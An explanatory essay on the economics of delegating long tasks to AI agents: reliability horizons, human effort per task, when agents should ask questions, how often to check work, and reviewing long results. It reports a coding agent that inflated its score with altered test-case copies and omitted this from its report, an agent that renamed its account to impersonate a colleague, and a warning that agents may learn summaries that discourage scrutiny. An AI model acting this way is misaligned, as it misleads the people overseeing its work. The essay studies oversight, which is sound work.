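METR's curve and Hamilton's fit the data about equally well, but Ord reports that their estimates of the 99% horizon (the length of task AI systems can finish 99% of the time) differ by a factor of twenty. He leans towards Hamilton's curve, which gives the shorter horizon, and thinks much useful work requires 99% reliability.

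### Which horizon matters to someone delegating

The horizon to use is the one at the success rate that the work needs, and this depends on what a failure costs. If a success saves s hours of human time and a failure wastes c hours, delegation breaks even when the gains and losses balance:

$$p \times s = (1-p) \times c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{c}{s + c}$$

If an eight-hour task takes a person 30 minutes to instruct and check, a success saves 7.5 hours. If a failure is obvious from the check, the person loses only the 30 minutes and can do the task by hand, so delegation saves time on average at any success rate above about 6%. If the person misses the fault and it later takes 30 hours to fix, the system has to succeed 80% of the time to break even. If the damage is equivalent to 750 hours of work, say from corrupted customer records, it has to succeed 99% of the time.

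On METR's curve, Opus 4.6 has about a 56% chance of completing an eight-hour task. Delegating such a task would save about four hours on average if failures are obvious, but lose about nine if each failure wastes 30 hours. Choosing 70-minute tasks would raise the chance of success to 80%, but each success would save much less time, so shorter tasks help only if failures also do less damage.

Noticing failures can matter as much as preventing them. Suppose the check catches nine failures in ten, and each caught failure wastes half an hour while each missed one wastes 30 hours. The average failure then wastes about 3.5 hours, and the break-even success rate drops from 80% to 32%, which Opus 4.6 exceeds. A person with a good test can therefore plan by roughly the 50% horizon, but without one they may need a horizon that nobody has measured. This assumes that a thorough check still fits into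 the 30 minutes, which gets harder as the results get larger.

When failures are easy to notice, the person can also have the system try again. Three independent attempts with a 50% chance each would produce at least one success 87.5% of the time. But if the system always completes a third of its tasks, always fails a third and has a 50% chance on the rest, three attempts would succeed on only 62.5% of them. Retrying doesn't help with the tasks it always fails, and the person may not know which those are until the attempts have failed.

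METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates and expects the same at higher reliability. If so, people who need reliable results will be able to delegate longer tasks later than the headline figures suggest. The two horizons of Opus 4.6 are about 3.4 doublings apart, which is roughly a year at one doubling every 3.6 months. If GPT-6 Astra's working week is a 50% horizon and its two horizons are as far apart as those of Opus 4.6, its 80% horizon is about four hours.

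## Human effort that grows with the length of the task

A task ten times as long brings no gain if it also takes ten times as much human time. Liang argues that this happens whenever part of a task is new to the AI system.

### Liang's model of novelty

Liang treats a task as a series of E small decisions. In a booking program, one of them might be whether a customer who cancels late gets a refund. The system can make many of these decisions correctly from general knowledge and what it knows of the person's wishes. The fraction it cannot infer is the task's *novelty*, written ν, and the person has to make those decisions. If each one takes the person one unit of effort, specifying the whole task takes νE units.

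Liang assumes that the effort of verifying, correcting and dividing up the work grows with the number of decisions too, since a task with twice as many decisions produces twice as much to inspect and twice as many mistakes. Total human effort, H, is then

$$H = \nu E + c_v E + c_c E + c_d E = (\nu + c_v + c_c + c_d)\,E$$

where c_v, c_c and c_d are the effort per decision of verifying, correcting and dividing up the work.

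If every hour of task length contains about the same number of decisions, H is human time in different units, and T/h is the same for tasks of any length. Liang's formula lacks the fixed part, a, of the earlier formula a + bT, so making a task longer doesn't spread a fixed amount of human effort over more work.

A more capable system lowers the four coefficients, but effort stays proportional to E until all four reach zero. Effort is then constant, because the person only states the goal once. Under the model, effort cannot grow at an intermediate rate, such as with the square root of E. Liang calls this the model's sharpest prediction and the one most likely to be wrong, and concedes that the model assumes proportional growth more than it derives it. If a constant share of decisions needs a person, effort must be proportional to the number of decisions, but it is an open question whether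 that share is constant in real tasks.

### Two formulas for checkpoints

Liang gives two reasons why the effort of correcting errors should grow with the task. The first is random drift. Each decision moves the work a small distance away from what the person wanted, and the distances add up, although errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If σ is the typical size of one error, the work strays by about σ√E over E decisions. A person who can tolerate a distance δ therefore has to check about once every (δ/σ)² decisions:

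$$\text{number of checks} \approx E \times \frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

With σ at 0.1 and δ at 1, a task of 1,000 decisions needs ten checks and a task of 10,000 needs a hundred.

The second reason is the compounding of small errors. If the system gets each decision right with probability p, it gets all E right with probability p^E, as in the earlier figure of 36.6% for 100 steps at 99%. To keep the chance of a faultless stretch above some target R, the person has to check every k decisions, where

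$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{\log R}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

and the brackets mean rounding down. For a target of 80%, k is 4 when the system is right 95% of the time, 22 at 99% and 223 at 99.9%.

Both formulas assume, as Ord's constant error rate does, that the risk per decision never changes, so the number of checks is proportional to E. Liang adds that longer intervals take a lot of engineering, because each further "nine" of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes about as much effort as the one before. But each nine also makes the interval about ten times as long. If the effort per nine is constant, developers can cut the number of checks by 90% each time they repeat it, which is a much better return than Liang suggests.

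### The simulation

Liang also simulated tasks of 10 to 5,000 decisions, with 50 runs for each length in each of four settings. Specifying a novel decision takes one unit of human effort, and correcting an error takes two. In the first three settings, the system gets 95% of routine decisions and 30% of novel ones right, and verifying takes 0.05 units per decision. In the fourth, a stronger system gets 99% of routine decisions and 70% of novel ones right and repairs four-fifths of its own errors, and verifying takes 0.02 units per decision. The table gives the effort per decision that these settings imply, next to the simulated total for the longest tasks.

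| Setting | Specifying | Verifying | Correcting | Calculated total | Simulated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty 10% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.377 |
| Novelty 30% | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.841 |
| Novelty 80% | 0.80 | 0.05 | 1.14 | 1.99 | 1.990 |
| Novelty 30%, stronger system | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.360 |

In every setting, effort grew almost exactly in proportion to E, because Liang assumed that every decision takes the same effort on average. A few lines of arithmetic give the same totals, and Liang acknowledges that the simulation illustrates the assumptions rather than testing them.

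Liang counts work without an AI system as one unit per decision, so at 80% novelty delegation takes twice as much effort as doing the job by hand. At 30% novelty, the stronger system takes less than half the total effort of the weaker one, almost entirely because it makes fewer errors that someone has to correct. Most of the remaining effort goes into specification. The weaker system's figures also depend on the odd assumption that it gets only 30% of novel decisions right even after a person specifies them. If it followed those instructions as reliably as it makes routine decisions, its total at 30% novelty would drop from 0.84 to 0.45.

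In a separate run, Liang varied how much of the person's intent the system could infer. When it could infer 99%, human effort fell to 0.06 units per decision, of which 0.05 was verification. Better inference alone therefore can't yield more than about 20 decisions per unit of human effort.

### One instruction that settles many choices

The model counts decisions one at a time, but an instruction such as "follow the conventions of the existing program" can settle hundreds of them. Liang accepts that high-level instructions may greatly reduce the effort of specification, but expects that effort to keep growing almost in proportion to the task, as E to the power 1 − ε for some small ε. Liang gives no derivation for this estimate. If all human effort grew this way, a task a thousand times as long would give only about twice as much work per human hour with ε at 0.1, but about 32 times as much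 with ε at 0.5.

Some work on coding agents suggests that short instructions can be enough for a large task. In *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026), a 926-word specification was enough for an entire coding agent. The paper recommends staying below 1,500 words and describing what the program should do instead of how. To find gaps in the specification, it suggests giving the text to two engineers or two AI systems and comparing how their programs behave. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to writing test tasks for agents, also advises stating the goal briefly and leaving the method open.

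*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) tested shorter specifications on five tasks from well-known open-source programs. Cutting the specification down to its requirements and success criteria raised the agents' running costs by about 26%, while the share of tasks solved fell by only 1.5 percentage points. Both estimates are uncertain enough to include no effect. If they are roughly right, the agents did extra work to find out what the person had left out, which is worthwhile when human time is the scarce resource. Agents could presumably find much of the missing information in the programs' existing code, but not a wish that nobody had written down.

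People who delegate long tasks to AI systems do not yet trust them to fill such gaps. Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, asked 16 professionals to specify the same long project for a colleague and for an AI system. They described the aim to the colleague and left room to explore, but wrote the AI system exhaustive step-by-step instructions and rules about when to stop and check in, because they expected it to take the instructions literally and keep going regardless. Nobody ran the specifications, so the study shows what these people thought an AI system needed. If they were wrong, some of the work people put into specifying long tasks is unnecessary.

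Writing everything down can also fail because the system loses track of long instructions. *CodeSpec* (2026) compared designs written as text with designs in executable form, which give a coding agent feedback while it works. Agents did about equally well with either form when the instructions were shorter than 3,000 words. With 3,000 to 5,000 words, they succeeded on 71.8% of tasks with the executable version and 43.8% with the text.

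People also may not know what they want until they see part of the result, and no initial instruction can cover preferences they have not yet formed. Liang imagines asking an agent to spend $10,000 on building an app that earns $100,000 a year. The goal takes one sentence to state, and a bank statement can verify it. But the person may object to an app that is legally doubtful or that collapses after six months, and may think of these objections only when the agent proposes such an app. Liang expects longer projects to raise more of these objections.

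### Learning during the task

Liang assumes that the system knows no more about the person's wishes at the end of a task than at the beginning. If it learned from each answer, novelty could fall as the work went on. For example, if the chance that the system needs help with its t-th decision were 1/t, it would need help about 5 times in the first 100 decisions, 7 in the first 1,000 and 10 in the first 10,000. Each tenfold increase in length would add only two or three answers. Liang considers such learning the most likely reason the model would fail, but wrote in March 2026 that no existing system learned this way within a task.

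Mathematical work on asking for help shows that human effort can, in principle, grow at an intermediate rate. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) consider an agent that can make irreparable mistakes. At every step, it faces a new situation and can either act or ask a mentor what to do. But they prove that, in the worst case, if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even though the mentor could have avoided one.

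If the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn, however, and an action that is safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones, the agent can ask a smaller and smaller share of the time while its extra risk of catastrophe, compared with the mentor's, falls towards zero. Apart from a slowly growing factor, the guaranteed limit on questions grows as the number of steps to the power (4n+1)/(4n+2), where n is the number of features that describe a situation. With one feature, making a run ten times as long multiplies the limit by about 6.8. With ten features, it multiplies the limit by about 9.5, which is close to Liang's proportional growth. An agent might need fewer questions than the limit allows.

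A follow-up paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), extends the guarantee to agents that must also do their job well, where earlier actions determine which situations come later. Both proofs cover only the number of questions the agent asks, so the time a person spends reading the finished work would be additional.

### Why learning is not enough

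Longer tasks could raise the throughput cap without limit only if every part of human effort grew more slowly than the task. Learning can slow the growth of specification effort enough, but not that of verification effort. In the example with 10,000 decisions, the person would answer about ten questions, but verifying at Liang's rate of 0.05 per decision would take 500 units of effort. For the cap to keep rising, machines would also have to do nearly all the checking, using methods such as tests or proofs, and repair the errors they found.

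Machine checking without learning reduces human effort, but the effort still grows in proportion to the length of the task. Liang models tasks whose results a machine can check to varying degrees. At 30% novelty, human effort is 0.37 per decision when no machine can check the result and 0.08 when a machine can check all of it, so full checking yields more than four times as much work for the same human effort. The effort remains proportional to length because a test can reject a wrong answer without showing which answer the person wanted.

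Checking can take up more expert time after a firm adopts AI. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) models an expert who validates the AI system's guidance and handles the problems that neither the system nor the workers can solve. Because the system supplies knowledge, the firm hires less knowledgeable workers, who rely on it for more of their problems. The expert then has more guidance to validate, and the number of workers one expert can support suddenly drops.

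### When a question is worth the interruption

A system that lacks a piece of information can also guess, which requires nothing from the person if the guess is right. Suppose an eight-hour task takes 30 minutes to instruct and check, and halfway through the system could ask a question, which would require one more decision and three minutes of the person's time. If it asks, the person gets 14.5 hours of work per human hour. If it guesses, and a wrong guess makes the result useless, the person gets on average 16 hours multiplied by the chance that the guess is right. Guessing is therefore better only if that chance is above 91%.

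The more human time a run takes, the more confident the agent must be to guess instead of asking. If instructing and checking take two hours instead of 30 minutes, the agent should ask unless it is at least 97.6% sure. The threshold is even higher if the person might miss the mistake at the final check. These figures assume the agent knows how likely it is to be right.

In early 2026, AI systems were bad at judging what to ask people. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) removed or obscured three to five necessary pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. Leading systems solved 75% to 89% of the tasks within three attempts when they were given all the information, but 4% to 24% when they had to decide what to ask a simulated person. The drop is steep partly because an agent had to fill every gap to pass. Training a smaller model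 to ask better questions improved both its questions and its results, so this weakness may not last.

Asking every question before the work started would not have helped much. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. Trinh and colleagues chose gaps that emerge during the work, so ordinary tasks may contain more that an agent could spot before starting.

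Answers also lose value if they come late. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) withheld part of the instructions and supplied it at different points in a run. On short tasks of 6 to 20 actions, agents that did not know the goal succeeded 40% of the time in three attempts. Telling them the goal 10% of the way through raised the success rate to 78%, almost as high as telling them at the start. Telling them 30% of the way through raised it only to 50%, and telling them more than 70% of the way through made no difference. Information about which data to use kept some of its value until about halfway through.

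On programming tasks the loss was much smaller. Agents that learned the goal 90% of the way through still succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 46% for those that never learned it. A late answer wastes work, but the agent can often redo that work. The systems tended to ask too late. Even the one that asked most often waited, on average, until 43% of the way through to ask its first question. On a long task, asking about the goal within the first few minutes also helps because the person who gave the instruction is probably still there.

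### Several agents and one person

The model in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, in which several agents share one person, also gives a rule for how long an agent should search existing records for a missing fact before it asks. Every failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the fact. For an agent that has no other work left, the best rule has two thresholds, each a number of failed searches. At one threshold the agent asks. At the other it stops searching while it waits for the answer. Until then it keeps searching whenever the person is unavailable, as long as

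$$\text{chance that the next search succeeds} \times (\text{cost of an answer} + \text{cost of the wait}) > \text{cost of a search}$$

In the paper's example, an answer costs 1, each period of waiting costs 1 and a search costs 0.1. The person is available half the time, so the expected wait is two periods. The first search has a 30% chance of success and an expected benefit of 0.9, well above its cost. After five failures, the chance has dropped to about 2% and searching is no longer worthwhile. When the agent should first ask depends on the cost of interrupting the person. If an interruption costs 1.5 or less, the agent asks at once and searches while it waits. If it costs 8, the agent asks after three failed searches, and if it costs 60, after six.

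One result counts against the idea that longer tasks save human attention. An agent that is missing a fact should often ask a person sooner if it has other work to do, because it can do that work while it waits, whereas searching for the fact would take time away from it. In one example, when one unit of other work is added, the chance that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75%. Long tasks usually contain more work that can go on without the missing fact, so the best policy for them may be to ask the person more often.

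The best question for the person to answer first depends on all the tasks in the queue. An urgent question normally comes first, but if its agent will probably find the answer by searching, the person may do better to help another agent. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, a policy that counted the delay each question causes to the others reduced total costs by an average of 18% compared with always asking, and by 29% compared with searching once and then asking. It saved only about 1% compared with a policy that weighed each agent's costs but ignored the queue. That saving rose to 12% with 48 tasks, so coordination matters most when one person directs many agents.

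In this model agents never act on a guess, so it can't be used to compare asking a question with risking a mistaken run. Chen and Chen (2026), in *JarvisBench*, tested agents that could guess. A separate AI system, called Jarvis, watched one or more working agents. When it judged that a choice belonged to the user, it paused the agent, asked the user one question and passed on the answer. Another AI system played the user, with a private profile of preferences and permissions. The test contains 20 tasks for single agents and ten projects in which two or three agents work on related parts.

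With GPT-5.6-Sol as the coordinator, scores out of 100 rose by 4.9 to 24.7 points on the single-agent tasks, depending on the working agent, and by 12.5 to 28.2 points on the projects. The single-agent tasks took fewer than one question each on average. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, went from 59.0 to 83.1 with 0.7 questions per task. With a weaker coordinator, GPT-OSS-120B, the same agent gained only half as much from slightly more questions, so asking the right question at the right moment mattered more than asking often.

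Chen and Chen selected tasks in which one answer from the user could make a large difference, and without the coordinator the user was unavailable after the first instruction. The gains therefore show how much a well-chosen question can help, and ordinary tasks would probably benefit less. Each task also had only one main decision for the user. If a task ten times as long contained ten such decisions, answering would take ten times as long, as in Liang's model, but at three minutes per answer the total would be only half an hour.

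## How often to check a long task

Someone who delegates a forty-hour task can check the work partway through as well as at the end. Each extra check takes human time, but it limits how much work the system can build on a mistake. The best interval lies between watching every step and checking only the result, where the combined total of time spent checking and work lost to mistakes is lowest.

### The best interval

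Let τ be the interval between checks, in hours of task length, and c the effort one check takes, converted into hours of machine work. Suppose the system makes errors at a constant rate λ, as in Ord's model, and each check finds any error present. Work done before the error is still good, but the system has to redo everything after it.

For each hour of work, checks cost c/τ. An interval contains λτ errors on average. An error is as likely to come early in the interval as late, so on average it spoils half the interval, τ/2. The loss is then λτ × τ/2 per interval, or λτ/2 per hour of work, and the total is

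$$\text{cost per hour of work} = \frac{c}{\tau} + \frac{\lambda \tau}{2}$$

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest where its derivative, −c/τ² + λ/2, is zero, which gives

$$\tau = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\lambda}}$$

At this interval the two terms are equal, so a person who spends far more on checks than they lose to errors is checking too often. The interval does not have to be exact, because one twice or half as long as the best raises the sum of the two terms by only 25%. METR's horizons may be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, but an interval based on a horizon that far off would raise the sum by only 6%.

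### The same rule for saving computer work

Operators of large computers face this choice when they decide how often to save the state of a long computation. Saving too rarely risks losing hours of work in a crash, but saving too often takes up much of the computer's time. Young published the formula in 1974 in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*. In his example, an IBM 360/50 failed about once every 14.7 hours of running and took 15 seconds to save its state, so the best interval was 21 minutes. A crash destroys the work done since the last save, whereas an AI system's error spoils the work done between the error and the next check, but the average loss is half an interval in both cases.

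Young assumed that saving takes much less time than the average gap between failures. Daly (2006), in *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps*, derived a more accurate formula without this assumption. If saving takes five minutes and the computer fails every six hours, Young's rule gives an interval of 60 minutes and Daly's gives 57. If it fails every 15 minutes, they give 12 and 9. Even so, Daly calculated that a slightly adjusted version of the simple rule never lengthens the whole run by more than 4.4%. He also found that the time needed to restart after a failure does not affect the best interval. Similarly, the time a person spends explaining a mistake to an AI system does not affect how often they should check, because they have to spend it whenever the mistake is found.

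Engineers now apply the rule to training AI systems. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a training run on 504 graphics processors, with a failure every 56 hours on average. At first, the saves were about three times as far apart as they should have been. Shortening the interval to 81.5 minutes brought the time taken up by saving and lost work to 1.82% of the running time, close to the 1.72% possible with the best interval.

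Operators usually notice a crash at once, but a mistaken assumption in an AI system's work may stay hidden for a long time. Computers have a similar problem with "silent" errors, which corrupt data without stopping the program. According to *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013), Young's formula is still approximately right for errors detected after a delay, if the computer can store all its earlier saves.

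### An example with a 12-hour horizon

This example is an illustrative calculation, not a published estimate. With a 50% horizon of 12 hours, λ is 0.058 per hour. If a check takes 15 minutes and an hour of human time is worth the same as an hour of machine work, c is 0.25 and the best interval is √(0.5/0.058), or 2.9 hours. Checks and spoiled work together add about 17% to the hours the task needs.

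Human time is usually worth more than that, because a fast system does an hour of task length in minutes and the computing may be cheap. If an hour of human time is worth ten hours of machine work, c rises to 2.5 and the best interval to 9.3 hours. The formula is less accurate for intervals this long, because it counts later errors in work the first has already spoiled, but the exact answer is still 8.5 hours.

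The longer interval yields more usable work per hour of checking but wastes more machine work. Checking every 2.9 hours yields about 11 hours of usable work for each hour of checking. Checking every 9.3 hours yields about 29, but the system has to redo almost a quarter of its work. Even if machine work cost nothing, an hour of checking could not yield more than 69 hours of usable work, because the system completes an average of 17.3 hours of work before it makes an error, and nothing it does after that is usable.

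A horizon four times as long only doubles the best interval between checks, since the interval depends on the square root of the error rate. Liang's rule, which keeps the chance of a faultless stretch above a fixed target, would quadruple it. But a longer stretch puts more work at risk, so the best interval allows a smaller chance of error in each stretch. In the first example, that chance falls from 16% with a 12-hour horizon to 8% with a 48-hour horizon. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the best interval will double about every seven months, and the checking needed per hour of work will halve in the same time.

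Checks may also take longer when there is more to read. Suppose a check takes 10 minutes plus 5 for each hour of work, as in the earlier example of growing human time. The person spends those 5 minutes per hour however they space the checks, so only the fixed 10 minutes affect the best interval, which is 2.4 hours. Without the fixed part, the person might as well check after every step.

### Errors that spoil more work

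Often nobody can tell where an error occurred, and the system has to go back to the last state that a person approved. Each error then loses a whole interval of work instead of half of one, which shortens the best interval by a factor of √2, from 2.9 hours to about 2.1. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derived this version of the rule for AI agents and tested it on GPT-6 Astra, using chains of 16 arithmetic steps. The system got about 5% of the steps wrong. A program checked the work perfectly, and the researchers counted a check as equal to 1, 4 or 16 steps. The rule predicted that the best of the intervals they tried would be 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively, and the measurements agreed.

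Damage can also grow faster than the delay. A wrong figure in a draft affects one document, but a day later other people may have used it in documents of their own. Suppose the loss, in hours, equals the square of the delay, so that an error found after two hours costs four hours and one found after three costs nine. The average loss per error is then τ²/3, and

$$\text{cost per hour of work} = \frac{c}{\tau} + \frac{\lambda \tau^2}{3}, \qquad \tau = \sqrt[3]{\frac{3c}{2\lambda}}$$

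The best interval now grows with the cube root of the horizon, so quadrupling the horizon makes the interval only 1.6 times as long. The table gives this interval, in hours of task length, when each check takes 15 minutes.

| 50% horizon | Loss equals delay, human hour worth 1 machine hour | Loss equals delay, human hour worth 10 | Loss equals delay squared, human hour worth 1 | Loss equals delay squared, human hour worth 10 |
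|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 2.9 | 9.3 | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| 48 hours | 5.9 | 18.6 | 3.0 | 6.4 |
| 192 hours | 11.8 | 37.2 | 4.7 | 10.1 |

As AI systems improve, they save human attention more slowly on work of this kind, where losses grow with the square of the delay. Going from a 12-hour horizon to a 192-hour one cuts the number of checks by 60%, compared with 75% when losses grow in proportion to the delay.

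### Whether late discovery costs more

All these results depend on errors taking longer to fix the later they are found. Otherwise, checking during the run would save no time, and a single check at the end would be best.

Software engineers have long believed that the cost of fixing a mistake rises steeply the longer it goes unfixed. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, traced nearly every statement of this belief to Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* and related work. By Boehm's figures, a mistake in the requirements that costs 1 unit to fix straight away costs 5 during design, 10 during coding and 50 during testing. Another Boehm chart, based on large systems at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs in the 1970s, shows the cost rising about a hundredfold, and less steeply for small projects. The individual data points behind that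 chart are unpublished.

Menzies and colleagues then tested the belief on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, using 47,376 records of defects. Developers had logged their working time and the stages at which each defect arose and was removed. The median time to fix a requirements mistake was 13 minutes at the requirements review, 10 when developers first tested units separately, 33 when they tested the units together and 24 when they tested the whole system. For coding mistakes, it was 10 minutes at the code review and 16 in acceptance tests with users. The largest rise, and the only one statistically distinguishable from chance, was from 8 minutes to 24 for planning mistakes found in unit tests.

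This is good evidence against a fiftyfold rise in fix times before delivery in projects like these, but weaker evidence that delay doesn't increase them at all. Fix times varied so much that the test could easily have missed a modest rise. All the teams used the same method, which includes reviews at every stage, and most projects were small, with a median team of six people. The data also stop at delivery, so they leave out mistakes that customers find.

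For AI systems, the best interval between checks depends largely on how much of the work done after an error is still usable. If the system has to redo only a tenth of that work, the best interval in the first example rises from 2.9 hours to 9.3, the same increase as if human time were worth ten times more. A misspelt name in a report may take a minute to correct even after a week, while a wrong choice of database can make the whole week's work useless.

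Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, tested the value of earlier checks with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images or played a cooking game. On average, people finished in 229 seconds with checks along the way and in 265 with a single check at the end, a reduction of 13.5%. The extra checks reduced the time by about 29% when the agent went wrong early and by 2% when it went wrong in the middle, but made people 4.5% slower when it went wrong late. Part of this result follows from the experiment's design, because every run in the comparison contained an error and the agent automatically redid all the steps after it. People also spent 38% less time on each check, which does not follow from that design. They had fewer steps to review, and many said that finding a mistake at the end of a long run was disorienting.

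Studies of real agents support the idea that errors can go unnoticed for a long time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs. The median error came 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before it showed up in the result was 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, the agents' own records contained evidence against the mistake before the failure, but the agents rarely acted on it. A person who looked a quarter of the way through could therefore have found many of these errors. The researchers used an AI system, Claude, to locate the errors. In the runs where human reviewers had marked the decisive mistake, Claude came within one step of it 59% of the time.

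Wang and colleagues judged that going back to an earlier state would have helped in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would probably have repeated it. For these errors, a check is useful only if the person also corrects what caused them.

Checking later can also save work, because systems repair some of their own errors. In *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026), agents recovered without help from 54.8% of 1,202 errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% of 201 errors in web tasks. Half of the recoveries took no more than two steps on the desktop and three on the web, although the slowest took 78 and 48. The error rate λ excludes these errors by definition, but someone who checks very often will see many of them and may spend time on a problem the system was about to solve.

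### Actions that cannot be undone

When an AI system is about to do something that nobody can undo, such as sending a confidential file, the check has to come first, whatever the regular interval. Prakash (2026), in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, gives the example of an agent that orders parts for a manufacturer. It collects quotes and chooses a supplier, then waits two days for a manager to approve the price before it places the order. Zhou and colleagues also suggest compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, even when the system seems accurate.

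Saving the agent's state gives no protection here and can add a new risk. Wang and colleagues note that an agent restored from a saved state can repeat actions that already took effect, including payments. They also describe an agent in a simulated company that was supposed to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some files were. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the next 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent to an earlier state would have left the account with the wrong name.

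A check before an irreversible action is worthwhile if the chance of an error, multiplied by the damage in hours of work, exceeds the time the check takes. In the first example, the chance of an error after 2.9 hours without a check is 16%, so a 15-minute check is worthwhile if a mistake would do damage worth more than 1.6 hours of work. If the chance were only 1%, the damage would have to exceed 25 hours. A large payment would justify the check even at 1%, while a routine email might not justify it even at 16%.

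The number of these checks depends on how many irreversible actions the task contains. A longer horizon reduces that number only when the risk becomes low enough to let some actions through without a check. The system can also prepare such actions and hold them for review together, so that someone approving forty draft emails is interrupted once instead of forty times. This works only if the rest of the task can continue in the meantime. Prakash's agent, for example, has to place an order before it can follow the delivery.

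### Missed errors and uneven risk

Real checks miss some errors, and the system then goes on building on them until a later check. If each check finds an error with probability q, and a missed error has the same chance of being found next time, the best interval is

$$\tau = \sqrt{\frac{c}{\lambda\,(1/q - 1/2)}}$$

In the first example, it falls from 2.9 hours to 2.7 if checks find 90% of errors, and to 1.7 if they find half. But a mistake that looked right to a person once will probably look right again. If people never find a certain kind of error, checking more often only takes more of their time.

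The other simplification is the constant error rate. Young remarked that computer failures tend to cluster, because people think they have fixed the cause when they haven't. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra's error rate varied sharply from step to step, even in their uniform arithmetic tasks. The early errors in the failed runs are also hard to reconcile with a constant rate. At a constant rate, the median error would come that early only if the systems failed at nearly everything they tried.

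Checking every task at the same interval wastes time when some tasks are riskier than others. The earlier example had an even mixture of tasks with half-lives of 100 hours and two hours. If a check takes 15 minutes and human and machine hours are valued equally, the best interval is 8.5 hours for the first kind and 1.2 hours for the second. Someone who cannot tell the two kinds apart does best to check every 1.7 hours, and loses about 25% more time to checks and spoiled work than someone who can.

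Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Cadence*, found this pattern in 300 programming tasks. They had one AI system check and advise an agent every 3, 5, 9 or 15 steps. On the 155 tasks the agent had failed alone, it succeeded 23.9% of the time with a check every 3 steps and 14.2% with one every 15. On the 145 it had solved alone, it succeeded at least 88% of the time at every interval, so frequent checks on those tasks mostly added cost.

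They then built a checker, also called Cadence, that waits longer after each satisfactory check and returns to the shortest interval when it finds serious trouble. With it, one agent solved 76 more of the 300 tasks than it did alone. The agent also used 30% less computing, measured in text processed, than it did with the leading alternative. The checker's advice probably accounts for part of the gain. A person could follow the same schedule, checking first soon after the start, when a wrong plan has spoiled little work, and then waiting longer after each check as long as the work looks sound.

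## Reviewing the result of a long unsupervised task

Someone has to accept or reject the finished result of a task, however often a person checks on it during the run. After a ten-minute task, the person still remembers what they asked for and can look at everything the agent did. After a forty-hour task, there is far more to look at, and the person was not there when the agent made its choices.

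An agent may leave the most important of these choices out of its summary. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent improve a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. The agent reported that the classifier's accuracy on the test cases had risen from 71.7% to 75%. It had achieved this by adding 80 training examples, but eight of them were altered copies of test cases, so the higher score was poor evidence of a better classifier. The agent did not mention the copies in its final report.

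Reading the full record instead can take hours. The longest third of the real programming sessions that Sun and colleagues collected had a median length of about 86,000 tokens, the pieces of text that language models process. That is roughly 65,000 words, or more than four hours of reading at 250 words a minute.

### What happens to people who supervise automation

Psychologists noticed the problem in people who supervised automatic machinery, long before there were AI agents. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get and the less they know about its current state. They are then badly prepared to step in when it fails, even though stepping in is the main reason they are there.

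Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. People made navigation decisions with varying amounts of control while using an expert system, a program that recommends or makes decisions. When the system failed, people who had been relying on it took longer to decide what to do. Slower decisions were associated with low "situation awareness", or understanding of what was going on. People who had kept more control lost less of this awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was the change from working things out to watching a machine do it.

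Someone reviewing a finished program or report usually has more time than an operator whose equipment has just failed. They can rebuild their understanding before deciding, but the time this takes counts towards h, the human time per delegation.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this research to AI agents and argue that supervising them weakens the abilities that supervision requires. They describe users who approve so many requests that they stop reading them. Experienced developers assume that an agent will do what its plan says, or that code is correct because it passed its tests. Other users take fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. These shortcuts save time and are most tempting when there is a lot to review.

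The paper is a position paper with no new experiment, and some of its evidence on AI agents comes from users' own accounts. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for someone to judge, while an agent takes actions, and that following a long plan is much harder than judging one page. They also warn of a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, agents may learn to write confident summaries that discourage a closer look.

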